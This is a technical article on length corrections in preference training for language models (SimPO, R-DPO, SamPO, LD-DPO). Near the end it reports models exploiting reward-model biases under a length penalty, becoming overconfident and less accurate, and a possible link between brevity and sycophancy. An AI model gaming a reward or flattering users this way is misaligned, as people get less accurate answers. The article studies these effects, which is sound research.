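Meng and colleagues tested averaging by training two versions of Mistral 7B using SimPO with and without it. The Base version had gone through supervised fine-tuning and was then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. The Instruct version started as an existing chat model and was then trained on pairs of its own answers. The main measure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

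| | Base: win rate | Base: characters | Instruct: win rate | Instruct: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 1,477 | 26.8% | 1,808 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 1,868 | 32.1% | 2,193 |
| SimPO with sums | 11.9% | 2,345 | 19.1% | 2,067 |

Without averaging, SimPO did worse than DPO in both settings and often produced long, repetitive text. Removing the target margin instead lowered the win rates much less, to 16.8% and 30.9%.

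The size of the drop may partly depend on the choice of β. Meng and colleagues list the values of β they used for SimPO, but give no separate value for SimPO with sums. At the Base value of 2.0, a difference of 70 between two sums gives a margin of 140. Nearly every pair would then have either the full weight or almost none, depending mostly on which response was longer. A fair test would use a β near 0.01.

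Comparisons with other reference-free losses are less controlled, but they avoid this problem because Meng and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates. For the last row, a stronger reward model labeled the pairs.

| Setting | RRHF (average) | SLiC-HF (sum) | ORPO (average) | CPO (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 11.6% | 10.9% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
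| Mistral 7B Instruct | 25.3% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 31.3% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, better labels | 37.9% | 33.9% | 38.1% | 34.1% |

RRHF beats SLiC-HF by 0.7 to 4.4 points, and ORPO ranges from 0.4 points behind CPO to 4.9 ahead. Averaging seems to help, but by much less than the 10 to 13 points in the SimPO test. All four losses include a likelihood term, which SimPO lacks, and this term may keep the policy from degenerating even when the preference term uses sums.

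When Meng and colleagues added a likelihood term to SimPO, its score with the better labels fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. SimPO, RRHF and ORPO all use averages, so much of SimPO's lead over the other two may come from leaving this term out.

Meng and colleagues also measured the Spearman (rank) correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length in a held-out set. It was 0.82 for SimPO with sums instead of averages, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. The model before preference training had a correlation similar to standard SimPO's, so training with averages added little dependence on length. DPO's intermediate value is consistent with the reference model partly correcting for length.

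These correlations do not predict how long a model's own answers will be. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, despite DPO's higher correlation. In the Base setting, SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's. Summing lengthened SimPO's answers in both settings on Arena-Hard, but in only one of the two on AlpacaEval 2. The low win rate of the Instruct version with sums therefore has less to do with the length of its answers than with their quality.

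### Adding the average to DPO

SimPO changes several things at once, so it cannot show whether DPO itself benefits from averaging. Three experiments address this more directly.

In the first, Meng and colleagues trained length-normalized DPO in the two Mistral settings. In the second, Lu and colleagues used the version rescaled by the pair's mean length, which needs no new β. The third is an ablation by Huang and colleagues, whose method weights each token separately. To get the weights, they prompt the starting model to choose the better of the two responses and record its attention to each token as it answers. The weights within a response add up to 1, and the loss multiplies the weighted log-ratio by |y| to restore the scale of a sum. The ablation removes that factor, which leaves a weighted average.

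| Experiment | Measure | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 21.0% |
| | Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8% | 21.7% |
| | Arena-Hard | 16.3% | 15.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 60.8% | 62.0% |
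| | Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 44.6% |
| | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.19 | 6.79 |

In the Base setting, averaging brought DPO almost level with SimPO's 21.5%, so SimPO's advantage there does not depend on omitting the reference model. In the Instruct setting, averaging lowered DPO's score by 5 points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the Base dataset has a strong length bias while the Instruct pairs have responses of similar length. This explains why averaging did not help in the Instruct setting, but not why it made DPO worse. For pairs of equal length, averaging is the same as changing β from pair to pair, so an unsuitable β is a plausible cause.

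Huang and colleagues changed β from 0.005 to 2.0 because removing the factor |y| reduces the scale of the loss. Their training responses averaged 357 tokens for chosen answers and 366 for rejected ones, so the conversion rule gives about 1.8. The new value is close to this, so a wrong scale probably did not cause the lower scores. But they report a search over β, with four values, only for the summed form, and the averaged form might have scored higher with its own search.

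The small gain on AlpacaEval is also less informative than the loss on Arena-Hard. When Huang and colleagues evaluated the summed version three times, the 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.6 points for AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and ±0.7 for Arena-Hard. These intervals cover variation between evaluations, not between training runs. The ablation is weak evidence about plain averaging, because the attention weights were far from equal. On average, the most heavily weighted token in a chosen response had 9% of the total weight, about 33 times its share in a plain average.

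In Lu and colleagues' experiments, averaging instead of summing made answers 24% shorter with little change in quality. The length-controlled win rate fell by half a point, and the average score on five other benchmarks fell from 52.8 to 52.4. They prefer their sampling method, SamPO, which had a win rate of 17.6%, and suggest that averaging hides useful variation among the tokens' log-ratios.

More recently, Khorasani and colleagues got better results than DPO with a method that includes averaging. The method also subtracts a larger margin when labelers state a stronger preference, and divides the result by a learned scale for each prompt. They show that differences in response length alone can distort this scale, and that averaging removes the distortion in a simplified case. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the full method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval, against 16.4%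 for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO, and its answers to a separate set of prompts were shorter than DPO's. The margins and the learned scale could account for part of the gain. SimPO scored below DPO in this test, so averaging without a reference model does not reliably beat DPO.

### Very short answers and other failures

Averaging can also make a model's answers too short. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts, then used GPT-4 to compare the results with the fine-tuned model's answers.

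| | Dialogue: win rate | Dialogue: tokens | Summaries: win rate | Summaries: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250.1 | 61.0% | 53.8 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 14.8 | 33.3% | 31.9 |

Many of SimPO's dialogue answers left out necessary content. In one example, the dataset's preferred answer offers to send some links, while SimPO's answer is only "Sure!" GPT-4 still gave SimPO a higher win rate than DPO, so this failure may not show up in the win rate alone. On summaries, the same tendency produced fragments, and SimPO clearly lost.

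The collapse may come from how SimPO weights tokens. If two pairs have similar margins, SimPO gives each token in a 6-token chosen response 50 times the weight of a token in a 300-token one. A few short, formulaic answers can then strongly influence the model's first words and when it stops. DPO gives all these tokens equal weight if the pairs have equal margins. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a different β might have avoided the collapse.

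The outcome also depended on the starting model. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 31.3% against DPO's 23.2%, with answers of 375 tokens against 422. On Tulu 2 13B, SimPO's win rate was 7.8%, below the 10.0% before preference training, and its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 40.6% to 29.6%. Lu and colleagues kept almost all training settings the same across methods for each model. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate varied between methods, so some of the poor results may reflect settings that did not suit SimPO.

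### Current use

The training of *Limite 1B*, a mathematics model from 2026, included length-normalized DPO. This stage used 140 updates of 128 pairs each, with β = 5. The pairs came from the mathematics part of a dataset released with the OLMo 3 models, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen solutions and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

The model's test scores suggest that its solutions became longer despite the averaging. On BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, the developers measured accuracy with limits of about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

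| | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 57.2% | 59.4% | 2.3 points |
| After DPO | 52.3% | 66.0% | 13.8 points |

After DPO, the longer limit improved the model's results far more, as we would expect if many more of its solutions exceeded the shorter limit. The two sets of runs also used different serving settings, which may account for some of the difference. Without a run that used sums on the same pairs, we can't tell whether averaging limited the growth in length. But when a large model writes the chosen responses, the dataset can easily favour long ones, and the formula for the averaged optimum gives no reason to expect that preference to disappear.

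TRL offers length-normalized DPO as the `sigmoid_norm` loss, which divides by the number of tokens the mask includes. Hugging Face credits the idea to SimPO, but unlike SimPO, this loss keeps DPO's reference model. Users who switch from the summed loss should also convert β, because a β of 0.1 on a 300-token response is equivalent to a summed β of about 0.0003.

The same conversion applies to the target in IPO. With τ = 0.1, the target for the difference between log-ratios is 5. With sums, 300-token responses can reach it with an average difference of 0.017 per token. With averages, the difference would have to be 5 per token, so the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model would typically have to be about 148 times as large for chosen tokens as for rejected ones. To keep the target equivalent for 300-token responses, τ would have to rise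 from 0.1 to 30.

Hugging Face's description of TRL's `ipo` option does not specify whether the option sums or averages the log-ratios over tokens. The artificial test described earlier can show which one an installed version does. If ten chosen tokens each have a log-ratio of 1 and all rejected tokens have a log-ratio of 0, the IPO loss at τ = 0.1 is (10 − 5)² = 25 with sums and (1 − 5)² = 16 with averages.

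## Length corrections that keep the sum

Averaging over tokens gives every response the same total weight, whatever its length. R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO instead keep a sum in the DPO loss. R-DPO adds a penalty for each token, SamPO sums over the same number of tokens from each response, and LD-DPO gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response that lie beyond the length of the shorter one.

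The pair used earlier to show how length changes the updates is a good test of these corrections. One response has 300 tokens and the other 100, and training has lowered the average log-ratio per token to −0.025 in the chosen response and −0.075 in the rejected one. The next table gives the margin and the weight of the update at β = 0.1. The letter α stands for a different constant in R-DPO than in LD-DPO.

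| | Chosen 300, rejected 100: margin | Weight | Chosen 100, rejected 300: margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.050 | 2.0 | 0.012 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.050 |
| SamPO, average draw | 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.5 | 0.038 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.044 | 1.25 | 0.022 |

SamPO removes DPO's fourfold imbalance between the two pairs, LD-DPO reduces it to a factor of two, and R-DPO reverses it.

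### R-DPO: a price per token

Park and colleagues start from the quantity that the policy should maximize in RLHF and subtract α for every token:

average of [r(x, y) − α|y|] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The optimal policy has the same form as before, with r − α|y| in place of r:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log-ratio of y + α|y| + β log Z(x).

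The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the two rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels and the loss becomes −log σ(adjusted margin), where

adjusted margin = DPO margin + α(|y_w| − |y_l|).

The label reflects everything people liked about the chosen response, possibly including its length. The penalty has a plus sign because it attributes part of the preference to length, so the log-ratios have to account only for the rest.

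The lengths are constants, so the new term has no gradient of its own and only changes the weight of the pair. At the first update, when both log-ratios are 0, the pair with the longer chosen response has an adjusted margin of 0.01 × 200 = 2. Its weight is 0.012 instead of DPO's 0.050. With the labels swapped, the adjusted margin is −2 and the weight is 0.088.

Park and colleagues describe the term as an extra learning rate for each example. It also changes the DPO margin that training has to reach. For the model to assign a probability of 90% to the recorded choice, the adjusted margin must be 2.2. This requires a DPO margin of 0.2 when the chosen response is the longer one and 4.2 when it is the shorter one.

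On Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries, the penalty kept Pythia 2.8B's answers much closer in length to those of the fine-tuned model. Some penalized runs with a small β produced answers about as long as those from plain DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. These runs had also moved further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence.

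At the same β, R-DPO's win rate was slightly higher than DPO's on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, R-DPO's shorter answers may be somewhat better than DPO's despite the similar win rates.

The dialogue run at β = 0.1 showed a clearer advantage for R-DPO. DPO's win rate peaked early, while R-DPO's rose steadily over two passes through the data and finished higher. The final R-DPO model had less than 40% of DPO's KL divergence, and its answers were little more than half as long as DPO's. The paper gives α = 0.1 for this run, ten times the largest value in its main dialogue comparison.

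The right α depends on how much people value length for its own sake. If each extra token adds s to the reward, setting α = s removes that preference. We can estimate s roughly from the length gap in the dialogue data, which is 3.9 tokens and, by the earlier approximation, equals s × v. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 37 tokens, half that of the whole dataset, s is about 0.003. An α of 0.01 is more than three times as large and should make the optimal policy's answers shorter than the reference model's. The trained model's answers were still slightly longer, so either training stopped well short of the optimum or quality and length are related in a way that this estimate leaves out.

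### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues keep the DPO loss but sum the log-ratios of only m tokens drawn at random from each response, where m is the length of the shorter response. For the example pair, the sums use all 100 tokens of the shorter response and a random 100 of the longer one's 300. The model still processes both responses in full, so each sampled token keeps its usual context.

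On average over the draws, the margin is

β × m × (a_w − a_l),

where a_w and a_l are again the average log-ratios per token. This is the rescaled average from the previous section with the shorter length in place of the mean length, or 100 in place of 200 for this pair. Yet Tulu 2 13B's answers stayed much longer with SamPO than with the rescaled average. The difference can come only from the smaller scale, from the random draws or from chance variation between runs.

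The draws add a good deal of noise. Suppose the log-ratios within the 300-token response have a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum of 100 of them, drawn without replacement, then has a standard deviation of about 4.1. At β = 0.1, this gives the margin a standard deviation of about 0.41, while its average for this pair is only 0.5.

SamPO raised Tulu's average score from 40.59 to 49.73 on the pairs with shorter chosen responses. IFEval, which rose from 6.0 to 33.9, accounts for three fifths of that increase. The increase only returned the average to its level before training, so SamPO prevented the damage but produced almost no improvement from these pairs. On the pairs with longer chosen responses, the average barely changed, from 50.99 to 50.75.

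On the full dataset, SamPO scored 52.81 and DPO scored 51.97. The same paper's main comparison lists a DPO score of 52.80 for the same model and data, so SamPO's gain is about the same size as the difference between the two DPO results.

Lu and colleagues also tested R-DPO, which their tables call "Length-normed DPO" although it does not average the token log-probabilities. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average answer lengths in tokens.

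| | Tulu 2 13B: win rate | Tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.0% | 262 | 22.9% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 | 23.2% | 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.4% | 250 | 27.4% | 377 |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 | 32.0% | 375 |

R-DPO controlled Tulu's length better, while SamPO had the higher win rate on both models.

SamPO does not always shorten answers. For Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data, compared with DPO, it raised the win rate against the fine-tuned model from 74.5% to 82.8% and cut the average answer from 250 tokens to 113. On the Reddit summaries, it also raised the win rate, from 61.0% to 65.7%, but increased the average length from 54 tokens to 70.

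A larger test used a model based on Qwen1.5-72B and about 480,000 preference pairs. A team of 30 annotators marked answers as acceptable or incorrect on reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play, with 500 to 1,000 test cases for each. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. Logical reasoning improved most, from 73.3% with DPO to 83.6% with SamPO. Lu and colleagues do not report answer lengths for this test, so it supports the claim that SamPO improves quality but not the claim that it reduces verbosity.

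### LD-DPO: a discount on the excess

Liu and colleagues treat the first m tokens of both responses as usual, where m is again the shorter length. They raise the probability of every later token to a power α between 0 and 1. Since log pᵅ = α log p, a response's log-ratio becomes

sum of the first m token log-ratios + α × sum of the remaining ones.

Setting α = 1 gives DPO, and setting α = 0 drops all tokens beyond the length of the shorter response from the loss. With α = 0.5, the 300-token response in the example counts as 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 200 tokens.

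LD-DPO weights tokens by position, so its effect depends on where the decisive content lies. Suppose the chosen response is a 300-token solution that reaches the right result in its last line, and the rejected response is a 100-token wrong guess. At α = 0, LD-DPO trains on the opening of the solution but not on its result. At α = 0.5, the result gets half the weight of the opening. If the longer response is the rejected one and goes wrong only near the end, the error likewise gets less weight, so training penalizes it less.

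SamPO also drops late tokens, but no more often than early ones. Each token of the 300-token response has a one-in-three chance of entering the sum. If a training run uses each pair only once, as many do, the decisive token has a two-in-three chance of getting no direct update. With a 5,000-token solution and a 500-token guess, each token of the solution has only a one-in-ten chance of entering the sum. R-DPO keeps every token but lowers the weight of the whole pair if the correct solution is the longer response.

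Liu and colleagues' search over α suggests that later text matters. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average answer became much shorter as α fell from 1 to 0.5 and changed little below that. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench peaked at 0.5 and fell at lower values. They attribute this drop to the loss of genuine preferences expressed in the later text. The best value was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. They suggest that more capable models are less sensitive to length, though three model families are little evidence of a trend.

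The following table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the six models, all trained on UltraFeedback, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Base | 6.7% (266) | 7.6% (198) | 8.8% (259) | 10.4% (208) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 26.1% (484) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 12.6% (235) | 12.2% (155) | 14.6% (200) | 16.8% (144) |
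| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 40.8% (368) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2 7B Base | 10.2% (204) | 8.8% (168) | 10.9% (187) | 12.1% (155) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 37.1% (399) | 40.9% (356) |

Liu and colleagues report that LD-DPO shortens responses by 10–40% relative to DPO, though the lengths in this table give 8–39%. LD-DPO also had the highest win rate for every model, 1.9 to 5.3 points above DPO, and the highest MT-Bench score. On Arena-Hard, which they report in detail for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate rose only from 27.6% to 28.0%, while the average answer shrank from 560 tokens to 485.

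The comparison favours LD-DPO in one respect, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its α on each model but list only one, 0.05, for R-DPO. That value is very large for responses of this length. A gap of 200 tokens shifts the margin by 10, so at the first update a pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens shorter has about 22,000 times the weight of a pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens longer. A smaller α might have kept more of the useful training signal from long chosen responses.

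SamPO looks much weaker here than in its original paper. Both papers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, but SamPO's advantage over DPO was 8.8 points in Lu and colleagues' test and 0.6 points in Liu and colleagues' test. Training and evaluation settings must therefore matter a great deal, and a ranking of the three corrections from either paper alone would be unreliable.

### Sums with unequal weights

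LD-DPO is a special case of a weighted sum, in which each token's log-ratio has its own weight w_t:

margin = β × Σ w_t × (log-ratio of chosen token t) − β × Σ w_t × (log-ratio of rejected token t).

DPO gives every token a weight of 1. LD-DPO gives earlier tokens a weight of 1 and later tokens a weight of α, and SamPO assigns each token 1 or 0 at random. Two methods from 2026 try to give larger weights to the tokens that matter most for quality.

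Huang and colleagues use the attention weights described earlier. They have the model judge each pair twice, with the responses in opposite order, and average the results. The first token attracts a large share of attention whatever it is, so they reset its weight to the average. The most heavily weighted tokens include "Yes", "No", "False" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't".

Zhao and colleagues compute the weights, which they call credit, with a small neural network trained alongside the policy. Its inputs are the size of a token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The network added about 7% to the training time of a 3-billion-parameter model.

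Both methods scale the weights to average 1 within each response, so they redistribute weight among its tokens without correcting for its length. A 300-token response still has three times the total weight of a 100-token one. If all the tokens within each response have the same log-ratio, the margins for the example pair are 0 and 2.0, as in DPO.

The two papers give opposite interpretations of a large weight. Huang and colleagues derive the loss from a KL penalty that is stricter for important tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe high credit as a looser penalty that lets the policy move further from the reference model. But their own formula for a token's reward multiplies its log-ratio by β_t, the strength of the penalty at that position. Substituting this formula into the margin gives a weight of β_t/β, not the β/β_t they write, so Huang and colleagues' reading is correct. A heavily weighted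 token has a larger gradient at first but needs a smaller change in log-ratio to produce a given margin.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing their loss does not exactly reach the optimum of their weighted objective. They prove an upper bound on the distance between the resulting policy and the optimal one, which grows with the largest deviation of a token's weight from 1. This distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. In a 357-token response, their most heavily weighted token typically has a weight of about 33, and the bound is then below 1 only if no token's log-ratio exceeds about 0.00002. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about the policies they trained.

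The experimental results are stronger than the theory, but uneven. The table compares both methods with DPO, using length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval.

| Experiment | Measure | DPO | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Base | AlpacaEval | 22.9% | 21.6% |
| | Arena-Hard | 38.5% | 49.7% |
| | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.54 | 6.52 |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 49.0% | 60.8% |
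| | Arena-Hard | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.73 | 7.19 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| | Arena-Hard | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.2 | 6.9 |

Attention weights helped most on Arena-Hard for one starting model and on AlpacaEval for the other. Learned credit improved both win rates but made the AlpacaEval answers 21% longer than DPO's, as one might expect from a method that doesn't remove the dependence on length. With a second set of labels, its model scored at least 9.4 on MT-Bench's writing, role-play, science and humanities questions but only 3.9 on mathematics, 4.5 on reasoning and 4.6 on coding. Zhao and colleagues don't break down DPO's scores this way, so we can't tell which of these scores fell during training.

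### How much length is legitimate

Some prompts need long answers. Suppose a user asks for a list of all 50 US states. The complete answer has 300 tokens, and the rejected one stops after 100.

R-DPO penalises every token equally, whatever the prompt. At α = 0.01, the complete list, which is 200 tokens longer than the incomplete one, gets a penalty that is 2 larger. Its reward must therefore be more than 2 higher for the optimal policy to favour it over the incomplete list more strongly than the reference model did. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that more than 88% of people must prefer it. If only 80% do, R-DPO shifts the policy towards the incomplete list despite that majority. For a difference of 20 tokens, the threshold is only 55%. R-DPO therefore suits data in which extra length is mostly padding and the two responses differ moderately in length.

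SamPO does not penalize length, but it assumes that a response's quality shows in its average token. A complete list can be better than a short one because it has more entries, even if the entries themselves are no better. The model can still learn this difference from the short list's end token, because SamPO always includes every token of the shorter response.

LD-DPO gives full weight to a response's tokens up to the length of the shorter response in the pair, and multiplies the log-probabilities of any remaining tokens by a fixed fraction α. The weight of a long response therefore depends on the length of the response it is paired with. The 300-token complete list would keep its full weight against another 300-token answer, but at α = 0.5 it loses a third of its weight against the 100-token one, because its last 200 tokens count half.

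The original DPO derivation does not apply to SamPO or LD-DPO, just as it does not apply with averaging. Their multiplier on a response's log-ratios depends on the length of the other response, so the loss is not based on a single reward for each response. In R-DPO, by contrast, each response has its own score, and β log Z(x) cancels exactly.

### When one correction strengthens another bias

A length correction can successfully correct for length and still make the model worse. In one such failure, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, a correction reduces the reward for one superficial feature, and the model then learns to exploit another feature correlated with the first.

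Their example is the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts using a separate reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted λ/100 per token from the reward, and did four training runs for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
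| Average answer in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues plausibly suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers well. Part of the lost accuracy could instead come directly from brevity, because a shorter answer leaves less room to work out or state the facts, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

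Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses that eight language models gave to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward for brevity could therefore favour sycophantic responses, although the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

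The finding applies most directly to R-DPO, whose optimal policy is the one obtained by subtracting α|y| from the reward. But Lamparth and colleagues did not train a model with R-DPO, SamPO or LD-DPO, and their penalty was nominally much larger. With a penalty of 0.08 per token and β = 0.02, each extra token divides the optimal policy's probability of a response by e⁴, or about 55. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, R-DPO divides it by only about 1.1. The comparison is rough because the reward scales differ and GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers.

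Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true reward of every response is known. Their proof uses one reward, one correction and one test set with four reference models. The test results are identical in all four cases, but the trained policies have different outcomes.

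One published correction for reward models estimates the effect of length on the reward and subtracts it. Over all AlpacaEval prompts together, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models then tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend tests with at least two reference models of different origins, covering confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

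## What happens to the two sums during training

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO change how much tokens or pairs count, but like plain DPO, they compare the two responses only with each other. The loss can therefore decrease while the chosen response becomes less likely, as in the running example. In practice, training often lowers both log-probabilities, with the rejected one falling faster.

### Both sums can fall while the margin grows

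Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −210 to a 300-token chosen response and −205 to a rejected response. The table shows how the log-probabilities of this invented pair change under the model being trained, with β = 0.1.

| Stage | Chosen sum | Rejected sum | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −210 | −205 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
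| Middle | −215 | −225 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Late | −230 | −260 | −2.0 | −5.5 | 3.5 | 0.030 |

The loss ends close to 0, yet the policy has become about 485 million times less likely to generate the chosen response. The average log-probability per token falls only from −0.70 to −0.77, so a typical token loses about 6% of its probability.

Some decline is normal, because the log-probability of responses generated by the reference model falls on average during training. But this average covers chosen and rejected responses together, so the log-probability of the chosen ones could still rise if that of the rejected ones fell by more.

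In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the decline "likelihood displacement". They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training lowers the loss on the dataset.

### Where the probability goes

Responses outside the pair gain whatever probability the pair loses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

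A long response is extremely improbable from the start, so the probability it loses is negligible in itself. The decline matters because the same parameter changes also affect related responses, including those the policy generates.

The shift is easy to see when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues asked three models whether a given statement was something they would say, and ran DPO on one prompt at a time for 100 updates. In the table, ␣ marks a space at the start of a token.

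| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Main gains after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | ␣Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, ␣Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
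| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86 |

The third column gives the largest fall between any two updates, which can differ greatly from the change between start and end. In four of the six cases, the chosen token finished above its starting probability in every stable run. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five updates, but after 100 updates that gain had moved to other spellings of "no". Probability can therefore move to an answer with the opposite meaning, though in these runs it mostly did not stay there.

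### Why the chosen response loses probability

A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding, which is the same in every context. When the chosen and rejected responses are one token each, a DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

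In an invented example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, the second coordinate stands for negation. The hidden embedding moves by (1, 1) − (−1, 2) = (2, −1).

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1, 2) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Yes | (1, −1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

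The log-ratio of "No" minus that of "Never" is now 5, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.474. But the probability of "No" has also fallen, by more than a third. "Never" expresses negation more strongly than "No", so the difference between them points towards "Yes".

The example keeps the unembeddings fixed, but actual training changes them too. This directly raises the logit of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. If training could change each logit separately, the chosen token would always gain probability.

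In longer responses, each position has its own hidden embedding. Lowering the probability of rejected tokens also affects chosen tokens at positions with similar embeddings. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, and the score replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1.

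The score also depends on length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, the score would equal |y_w| × (|y_l| − |y_w|). A pair with a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 300 would score 20,000, and swapping the lengths would give −60,000. Real embeddings differ, but for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between them were positive. Pairs with longer rejected responses therefore tend to have high scores.

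To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability when scores were lowest. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits between the texts and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict these decreases.

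### Training on refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and trained on 85% of them. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a separate reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals.

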